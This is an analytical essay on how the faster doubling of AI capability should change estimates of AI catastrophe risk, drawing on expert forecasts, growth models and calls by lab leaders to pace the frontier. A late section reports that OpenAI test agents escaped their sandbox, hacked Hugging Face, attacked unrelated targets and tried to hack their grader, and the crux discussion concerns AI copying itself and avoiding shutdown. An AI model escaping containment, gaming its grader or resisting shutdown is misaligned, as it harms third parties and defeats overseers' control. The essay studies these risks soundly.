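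The rapid scenario also requires AI that can write prize-winning novels and robots that can fix plumbing, and a software trend provides little information about either. Suppose the trend rules out slow progress and leaves the odds between moderate and rapid progress unchanged. The likelihood ratio is then between 1.2 and 1.3, whatever the risk under moderate progress. With the middle assumption, the risk by 2100 rises from 5% to 6%. The update is small because the panel had given slow progress only a 25% chance, and most of that probability moves to the moderate scenario.

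The trend could also favour rapid over moderate progress. If, hypothetically, it is twice as likely under moderate progress and three times as likely under rapid progress as it is under slow progress, the ratio is again about 1.2.

These calculations depend on a guess about how the trend bears on each scenario, because the scenarios describe levels of ability, not rates of improvement. METR (2025) and the institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about the rate itself. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would accelerate threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. By Carlsmith's bound, seeing an event they had given a 20% chance can multiply a coherent person's estimate of the risk by at most five.

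LEAP's panellists raised their expectations of AI's overall impact only modestly between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Both times, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

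### A gap that lasts until 2100

The odds ratio surprisingly does not shrink between 2050 and 2100. If slow progress only delayed powerful AI, the slow world would gradually catch up with the fast one in both capability and risk. For example, if it ran 15 years behind, its risk by 2100 would equal the fast world's risk by 2085. That would be 8.5% if the panel's rapid-progress risk rose steadily from 5% by 2050 to 10% by 2100, but the median expert's forecast for slow progress by 2100 was 2%.

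The medians imply that if no catastrophe has happened by 2050, the risk of one by 2100 is about 1% if progress before 2030 was slow and about 5% if it was rapid. The experts apparently think the pace of progress over four years in the 2020s will still make a fivefold difference to the risk in the second half of the century.

They may believe that a slower start allows preparation that keeps reducing risk, or that slow progress by 2030 would suggest AI will never become very powerful. They may also have chosen a multiplier that felt right and used it for both dates. But in Karger and colleagues' study, one economist expected AI to reach similar abilities by 2050 in all three scenarios, and another thought its state in 2030 had little bearing on its state in 2050. Anyone who agrees with these economists should use a ratio much closer to 1 for the risk by 2100 than the panel's figures give,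 unless they think the early years are dangerous in themselves.

Nobody can check the figures for 2100 soon, but the panel also forecast cybercrime losses for 2026, 2028 and 2031. The median expert expects Americans to report losses of $46 billion to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The forecasts for 2026 already differ, at $25 billion and $31 billion. Accurate forecasts of these losses would show that the panel has some skill at tracing the effects of faster AI, but they would be only weak evidence that it can judge the risk of mass death.

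### Limits of the medians

A ratio of two medians can describe a view that hardly anyone holds. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10% in both scenarios, another puts it at 2% in both, and a third puts it at 0.1% if progress is slow and 20% if it is rapid. The medians are then 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, the same as the panel's figures for 2100, but two of the three forecasters think speed makes no difference to the risk.

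The institute did calculate individual experts' ratios for a different comparison, AI's share of all catastrophic risk. Under rapid progress, the median forecast was 15% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% for one caused by AI, which makes AI's share two thirds. The median of the experts' individual shares was also about two thirds. This agreement is mildly reassuring about using medians to calculate ratios, but it doesn't show that the two methods would also agree when comparing scenarios.

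Under slow progress, AI's median share of the total catastrophe risk was about 30%. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is roughly 7%. The odds ratio for a catastrophe from any cause is then about 2.5, less than half the ratio for AI catastrophes alone. Someone whose "doom" includes nuclear war and natural pandemics should therefore update less on faster AI progress.

Some respondents wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as separate. If AI were used almost everywhere, more disasters might count as AI-caused even if disasters became no more common. But this probably explains little of the increase in AI risk between the scenarios, because the total risk also rises by about eight percentage points, as much as the AI risk does.

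A conditional forecast also does not show that speed causes the danger. Progress might be rapid because countries are racing each other, which could be dangerous at any speed, or slow because governments have imposed strict controls. This matters when deciding whether to slow AI down, because slowing progress would not necessarily end the race. It can be ignored when only updating on a trend, as long as the trend is equally good evidence of rapid progress whatever the cause.

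### Superforecasters, then and now

Superforecasters are less worried than the experts. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay that uses the survey for a personal estimate, gives their medians as 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, but does not specify whether these assume a particular scenario. If they don't, the 2100 figure is about half the 5% implied by the experts' answers under the middle assumption.

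Superforecasters answered much the same question in 2022, in a tournament on existential risk. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives their median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 2.1%, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their estimate for 2030 as 0.01%. The estimate for 2030 has since grown tenfold, even though four fewer years remain, while the estimate for 2100 has grown by only about 15%. Forecasters would revise this way if they had come to expect powerful AI sooner but did not think it more dangerous. However, the two groups may not contain the same people, and few forecasters can reliably tell one chance in 10,000 from one in 1,000.

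AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, which is higher than the median LEAP expert's forecast even under rapid progress. The organisers recruited different people for LEAP, so the lower forecast doesn't show that faster AI progress has made experts less worried. The choice of panel can evidently change the risk estimate more than METR's trend should.

### Why the forecasters disagreed

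Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures first.

The panel's other answers partly support this hope. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event does happen, the median expert put the chance that it comes by 2031 at 25%, and by 2035 at 50%. Together these answers imply only about a 16% chance of such a warning by 2031. Rapid progress would probably bring warnings sooner, but AI could still match the best human workers before any disaster of that size occurs.

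Governments might act without a major disaster. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, far higher than the chance of a major disaster by then. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count toward the forecast, because the models had already been released, but it makes 50% look reasonable or even low.

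### The biorisk study

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked about specific abilities instead of broad scenarios. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. This is an annual risk of an event thousands of times smaller than LEAP's catastrophe, so the percentages can't be compared with LEAP's, though the ratios can.

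The median expert's forecast rose from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The odds ratio is about 5, close to LEAP's ratio for rapid progress by 2050 or 2100. Generalist forecasters gave similar results.

Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A test result like this supports a much larger update than a doubling time does, because it almost exactly matches the condition the experts had considered. Someone who held both of the median expert's views should have raised their estimate about fivefold in response.

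The one good reason to update less is that an early pass might mean the test was easier, or less relevant to making weapons, than the experts had thought. But experts could also use this reason as an excuse for never updating, so anyone who relies on it should be able to name a harder test that would change their mind.

Participants also forecast the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk.

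The risk from the same ability therefore depends heavily on whether the safeguards are ready when it arrives. On the median expert's figures, each year that AI has the ability without the safeguards adds about 0.85 percentage points to the risk of such an epidemic. If faster progress brings the ability two years earlier but the screening laws arrive no sooner, the extra risk is about 1.7 points.

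## The argument that early, gradual AI is safer

The LEAP panel's median expert thinks an AI catastrophe is about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Some AI developers, by contrast, have thought that powerful AI was coming anyway and that humanity would be safer if it came early. Someone who accepts this should treat a shorter doubling time as evidence against catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio below 1.

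OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* is the best-known source for this view. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to see what is happening, adapt and regulate. The copy on the Alignment Forum, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, also compares four futures, in which AGI arrives soon or late and its takeoff, the move from the first AGI to far more powerful successors, is slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff. They expected that if AGI came soon, developers would coordinate more easily, and takeoff would be slower because there would be less unused computing power to exploit.

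OpenAI added that AGI developers would probably have to slow down together at critical moments. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this statement to an oil company's promise to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

### Early arrival and slow takeoff

A shorter doubling time is evidence about both when advanced AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be. Suppose, using invented thresholds, that AI begins to cause alarming accidents at a time horizon of 200 hours and could cause a catastrophe at 20,000 hours. The best public models start at 27 hours.

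| Growth of the time horizon | Months until alarming accidents | Months from then until a catastrophe is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 20 | 47 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 10 | 24 |
| Jumps fourfold now, then doubles every 7 months | 6 | 47 |

If the doubling time falls and stays low, both periods shrink in the same proportion. That points to an early arrival with a fast takeoff, which is not the combination OpenAI preferred. A one-off jump brings the accidents forward but leaves the same amount of time to learn from them. So people who agreed with OpenAI in 2023 can be alarmed by METR's trend now without contradicting themselves, especially if they think the cause is AI speeding up AI research.

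According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI later stopped expecting AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment and began to describe a continuous process. But progress can be continuous and still be fast, with capabilities doubling every few weeks.

### Why an early arrival might be safer

The argument from unused computing power is that AI could advance dangerously fast if hardware gets far ahead of ideas. Suppose chips get cheaper and more plentiful for twenty years before anyone knows how to build AGI. Whoever finds the method could run it on an enormous stock of hardware at once, and AI might go from harmless to overwhelming within weeks. If someone finds the method while chips are scarce, each further gain has to wait for more chips.

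The construction of so many data centres has weakened this argument. AI companies leave few chips idle, but they could switch chips from answering customers' questions to running AI researchers. A company that suddenly made its models ten times cheaper to run could move much of its hardware to research almost immediately. Limited hardware is therefore no longer certain to slow the takeoff, even if advanced AI arrives early.

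Cheap hardware also lets more groups build dangerous systems. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that more competitors would make a race worse, that small developers might have no safety team, and that inspectors would find them harder to monitor. In the worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a home computer. This is still a good reason to prefer that advanced AI arrive in 2030 rather than in 2060. But the field is already crowded (employees of nearly a dozen companies signed a letter on the pace of AI in July 2026), and METR's faster trend brings a 2,000-hour horizon forward by only 21 months. The number of serious developers will probably not change much in that time.

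An early AGI would also probably resemble today's language models, which do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. McAleese points out that safety research on current systems is more useful if the first superintelligence uses the same techniques. But if AI systems take over AI research from people, designs could change as much in one year as they otherwise would in ten, so even an early AGI might not resemble today's models.

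Finally, a superintelligence that shared human aims could protect humanity from other dangers, so every year without one leaves people exposed to them. McAleese divides these dangers into state risks and step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them. Step risks come with a particular event, such as inventing a new technology.

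McAleese uses Toby Ord's estimates to put the total state risk, from sources such as asteroids and nuclear war, at about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point, about 300 times as much, so on these figures state risks are no reason to hurry. Step risks from technologies other than AI, above all engineered pandemics, are much larger, at about 8% this century, and McAleese considers them the best argument for speed. Spread evenly over the century, they come to 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of McAleese's guess for the benefit of a year of research.

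This last argument matters only to someone whose "doom" includes catastrophes that AI does not cause.

### The growth model of risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop the idea of limiting exposure into a general argument for faster technological progress. They call the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time the hazard rate. Adding it up over the whole future gives the cumulative risk, X, and humanity survives with probability e^(−X). Their argument has five steps.

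1. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology, A. Each level combines dangerous inventions with protective ones.
2. The risk endured at each level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. The faster technology advances, the less time that is, so X = ∫ hazard(A) × (1 / speed at A) dA.
3. Passing through a range of levels twice as fast halves the risk endured in that range and changes nothing elsewhere. Acceleration therefore can't raise the cumulative risk. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed.
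4. The hazard rate may eventually fall because richer societies pay more for safety. Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have plenty, and they have more to lose. The hazard rate then rises and later falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve.
5. Acceleration brings the safer period forward. It can also make people more careful straight away, because they expect a better future and want to protect it.

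In the model, society consumes a fraction x of what technology allows and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. Because β is larger than α, a society that holds its consumption steady becomes safer as technology advances. Long-term survival is possible only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1.

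In the worked example, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving. If technology suddenly leaps ahead by ten years, humanity skips a decade with a cumulative risk of about 1.1%, which raises its chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

Counting only catastrophes before a set date reverses the direction of the update. The hazard rate in the example is still rising by 2% a year, so the leap immediately moves society to a more dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not work out the risk over the next ten years, but on their figures it would rise from about 1.10% to 1.34%. The leap multiplies the odds of a catastrophe within ten years by 1.22, but multiplies the odds of one ever happening by 0.97. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that people who care mainly about the short term may have reason to slow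 technology down.

### Does the growth model apply to AI?

The result in step 3 assumes that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together, including protective technology, but METR's trend covers only AI. If safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technological progress, faster progress can be disastrous. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard rate is A × x, and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² regardless of how fast technology advances. If A grows as (1 + t)^k, the cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive when k is below 1, but the risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain when k is above 1.

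The danger may also come from developing a technology, not from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If nobody changes policy, doubling the speed multiplies the risk endured over a given range of technology by 2^(ζ − 1):

- At ζ = 0, the risk halves.
- At ζ = 1, it stays the same.
- At ζ = 2, it doubles.

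AI plausibly belongs above 1, because companies that speed up may not have time to test each model fully.

A good policy response could change this. In the model, once society is spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which equals 5 with the paper's illustrative values. The planner sees that faster progress is more dangerous and immediately gives up more consumption to offset it.

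Real AI companies have no such planner. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected in 2019 that fear of falling behind rivals can lead countries to build dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) describes the same pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

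The philosopher David Thorstad made a different objection to an earlier version of the model. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, he argued that the model made consumption the source of danger, while the worst risks probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the newer model, in which the hazard rate depends directly on technology, answers his criticism. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, they say that the risk-minimising growth rate is usually positive and may well be high. Growth could still be too fast, and the model does not show whether AI has passed that point.

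### What is lost when there is less time

McAleese's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the risk rises when faster progress leaves less time for alignment research. McAleese starts from a 50% risk if superintelligence had arrived in 2022 and subtracts one percentage point for each year of research. The estimate here also assumes, unrealistically, that superintelligence arrives with the 2,000-hour horizon. At METR's old pace, that would be in mid-2030, when the risk would be about 42%. At the new pace, it would be 21 months earlier, when the risk would be about 43.8%. Even certainty about the new pace would therefore multiply the odds of catastrophe by only 1.07.

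The estimate is this low because McAleese treats every year of research as equally valuable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei strongly disagrees. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

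If he is right, speed did much less harm before capable agents existed than it does now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of research removes half a percentage point of risk before such agents exist and five points afterwards. Getting the agents five years early then adds 2.5 points of risk, while cutting the time from agents to superintelligence from four years to two adds 10. A fast takeoff would then be more dangerous than an early arrival, which is close to what OpenAI said in 2023.

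Governments also need time. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's giant tree-like creature who takes a day to say hello. AI took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

A small accident in July 2026 was of the kind that might make governments move faster. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that two OpenAI test models escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked the AI startup Hugging Face. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

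The incident was about as good a warning as a supporter of gradual progress could ask for, and people did respond to it. But in September Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months, which would be only about 8 to 14 months after the incident. In November, four months after the incident, Amodei was still outlining what a law might contain. The incident supports the view that warnings will come, but also the worry that progress is too fast for governments to make full use of them.

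### From the 2023 survey to the calls for a slower pace

In 2023, AI researchers disagreed about whether faster AI progress would be better. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current pace, and 38% a faster one (including 16% who chose "much faster").

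These answers are a poor guide to the likelihood ratio today. Someone could prefer faster progress because it would cure diseases sooner, while agreeing that it makes catastrophe more likely. "Current" also referred to the pace in 2023, and METR's time horizons now double about twice as fast as the long-run trend it first reported. A researcher who was content with the old pace might well think the new one is too fast.

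By 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies were asking for more time. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki were among those who signed the employees' letter in late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident.

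In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that the letter's 1,224 signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, though many headlines called it a demand for a slowdown. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went slightly further on the day the letter made the news, saying in a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden" itself against the new capabilities.

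In September Amodei called for a slowdown in three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that Altman promised to admit evaluators and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but that neither endorsed the whole plan.

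*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) rejects a pause but outlines legislation to control the pace of frontier AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the legislation would require a company with a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

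Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. It supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would delay that level by only 12 weeks, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the proposed law, would delay it by 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

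Such short waits would let little unused computing power build up. If the world's stock of AI chips tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would grow by about 30% during a 90-day wait. A pause of several years would let much more build up, unless governments also limited chip production.

These calls are consistent with OpenAI's position in 2023, when it already wanted a slow takeoff and joint slowdowns at critical moments. They are modest evidence that people close to the technology think speed has become dangerous. Companies give up revenue by slowing down, which makes the calls more credible, but a limit on everyone's speed would also protect the leading companies.

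### How different weights change the likelihood ratio

The table below combines the arguments using the earlier example of a fast and a slow world, with invented numbers. Each person gives the fast world a 40% chance and sees evidence twice as likely there as in the slow world. To estimate the risk in the fast world, they start with the risk in the slow world, subtract points for the advantages of early arrival, and add points for the lost time.

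| View | Risk if slow | Early arrival | Lost time | Risk if fast | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival matters most | 10% | −6 | +1 | 5% | 0.88 |
| The arguments cancel out | 10% | −4 | +4 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Lost time matters more | 10% | −2 | +8 | 16% | 1.10 |
| Lost time matters far more | 10% | −1 | +16 | 25% | 1.20 |
| Catastrophe is nearly certain at any pace | 98% | 0 | +0.5 | 98.5% | 1.05 |
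| Catastrophe is nearly impossible at any pace | 0.01% | 0 | +0.001 | 0.011% | 1.02 |

The advantages of an early arrival have shrunk since 2023, because the chips now exist, there are many developers, and 21 months make little difference to either. The time lost to a fast takeoff has become more valuable now that researchers have informative models to study and governments have a warning to act on. Ratios somewhat above 1 are therefore easier to defend today than ratios below 1.

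People at the two extremes barely update because they think the pace makes little difference. An extreme credence alone does not keep the ratio close to 1. Someone who puts the risk at 98% in the slow world and 99.5% in the fast one has a ratio of 1.23, the largest of these examples, because they think survival is four times as likely in the slow world. Their overall estimate still rises only from 98.6% to 98.9%.

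Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are close to the pessimistic extreme. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that any superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's would kill everyone. Their argument depends on how people build it, so building it two years later with the same methods would not help. Faster progress matters to them mainly because it leaves less time to stop the project. Someone who shares their view but thinks an international ban is possible should therefore have a ratio above 1.

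Häggström makes a similar point by comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 km/h to 50 is not enough and the driver has to stop. But a slower driver may have time to brake after seeing the edge, so the comparison supports a ratio near 1 only if the driver would see the edge too late at either speed.

Amodei is more optimistic than any of them, yet his view implies a larger update. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people build AI and could become very small if they make the right choices. Careful work takes time, so the risk should differ sharply between the slow world and the fast one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely. Someone who shares that doubt should expect less benefit from a slower pace, and so update less on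 a faster one.

Thorstad is near the sceptical extreme. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly and vastly surpass human intelligence depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. A doubling time that kept falling for years would count heavily against his premise that such growth is implausible, but a single fall followed by a constant doubling time would do little to undermine it. So far, METR's data support a single fall much better than a continuing one.

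## The search for evidence that would move sceptics and worried experts

Sceptics and worried experts can both see AI capabilities doubling faster without changing their estimates of the risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration to look for evidence that would change both groups' minds. In this kind of structured debate, opponents practise stating each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would move them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

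### Eight weeks of debate

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

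The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%.

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group used, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well.

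The organisers and participants collected about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a yes and the risk if the answer was yes. The organisers used the other figures to calculate the participants' estimates of the risk if the answer was no.

### How much an answer is worth

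Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far a person expects the answer to move their credence. If U is the catastrophe and C is a yes to the crux, then

value of information = P(C) × K(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U | not C), P(U))

K(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, measures how far a new credence p is from an old credence q. It is zero if the answer to a question leaves the credence unchanged. K takes proportional change into account, so it is about a hundred times larger for a move from 0.1% to 0.2% than for a move from 15% to 15.1%. A question has a high value only if its answer is uncertain and would change the credence.

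The researchers express each question's score as a percentage of the value of knowing whether AI will cause the catastrophe, which would be the most valuable thing to know. In their example, Alice puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Her likelihood ratio for a yes is about 1.6, but the question scores only 2.1%, which is still about as high as the concerned group's best questions scored.

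Questions scored higher when they were chosen to suit each participant. The median participant's best question scored about 5% in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. The researchers illustrate these scores with two hypothetical cruxes, and the table adds their likelihood ratios.

| Person | Risk before | Chance of yes | Risk after yes | Ratio for yes | Risk after no | Ratio for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
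| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 0.20 | 29.7% | 1.27 |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 3.5 | 0.41% | 0.41 |

A yes answer would be good news for the concerned person, such as a breakthrough in alignment, and bad news for the sceptic. Both think a yes is unlikely. It would more than triple the sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but that estimate would still be below 4%.

### Capability milestones and signs of danger

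Most questions about what AI can do scored badly. The table gives median scores for some of them, all with deadlines around 2030.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 0.48% | 0.00% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 0.20% | 0.00% |
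| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 0.41% | 0.01% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |

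The test for dangerous abilities did much better than the capability milestones in both groups. Disasters scored low, mainly because participants did not expect them by 2030. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe risk from 0.1% to 1.3% after two AI disasters of increasing size, a likelihood ratio of about 13, but gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance. A disaster would therefore be strong evidence if it happened, but waiting for one is a poor way to settle the argument.

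Participants gave more weight to signs that AI was improving itself than to signs of other capabilities. One question was whether the computing power needed for the best performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. Most participants thought this could hardly happen unless AI was finding ways to improve its own efficiency. Such a fall would triple the median sceptic's risk estimate, from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the concerned group's answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

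A milestone may also score badly because it is only weak evidence about overall progress. The LEAP panel's later forecasts suggest that learning the overall pace would score higher. Under the earlier middle assumption for moderate progress, learning which of the panel's three scenarios holds in 2030 would score about 4%. This figure is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's views.

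Participants disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would be good or bad news. If world output grew by more than 15% in a year by 2070, ten said they would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it, including six of the 11 concerned participants, and four would not change it. Some would take such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful.

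Each group's most valuable question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The researchers think participants would take such a change as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, rather than simply defer to their peers. The median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds.

### The best shared crux

The question of whether AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown came closest to a crux for both sides. The answer counts as yes only if METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator concludes that leading models can do all three outside the laboratory.

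The researchers compared every possible pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant to see how far the answer would narrow their disagreement. In the median pair, the sceptic (alias Blake) put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant (alias Yael) put it at 22.9%. If the answer were yes, Blake's estimate would hardly change but Yael's would rise to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points. If it were no, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

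Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Using a compromise of about 22%, the researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Under Yael's own probabilities, however, the possible changes cancel out, as Carlsmith's rule requires, so the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The gap narrows on average only if Yael has overestimated the chance of a yes.

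Blake was unusually hard to move. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, which would still leave most of the gap between sceptics and concerned participants. Some concerned participants would find a yes reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the dangerous abilities in time for people to respond.

### Agreement about arrival, disagreement about what follows

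Capability milestones could do little to resolve the disagreement because both groups already expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. If the risk after arrival stays fixed, becoming certain that such AI will arrive would multiply the sceptic's risk estimate by at most 1.11 and the concerned participant's by at most 1.14.

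The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and societies that might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. They also saw no strong reason to think AI would develop goals that require killing everyone. Concerned participants expected powerful AI to lead quickly to far more capable AI, and thought many goals it might have would make humans an obstacle.

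The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. These covered a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being. The table gives the medians, which do not add up exactly.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

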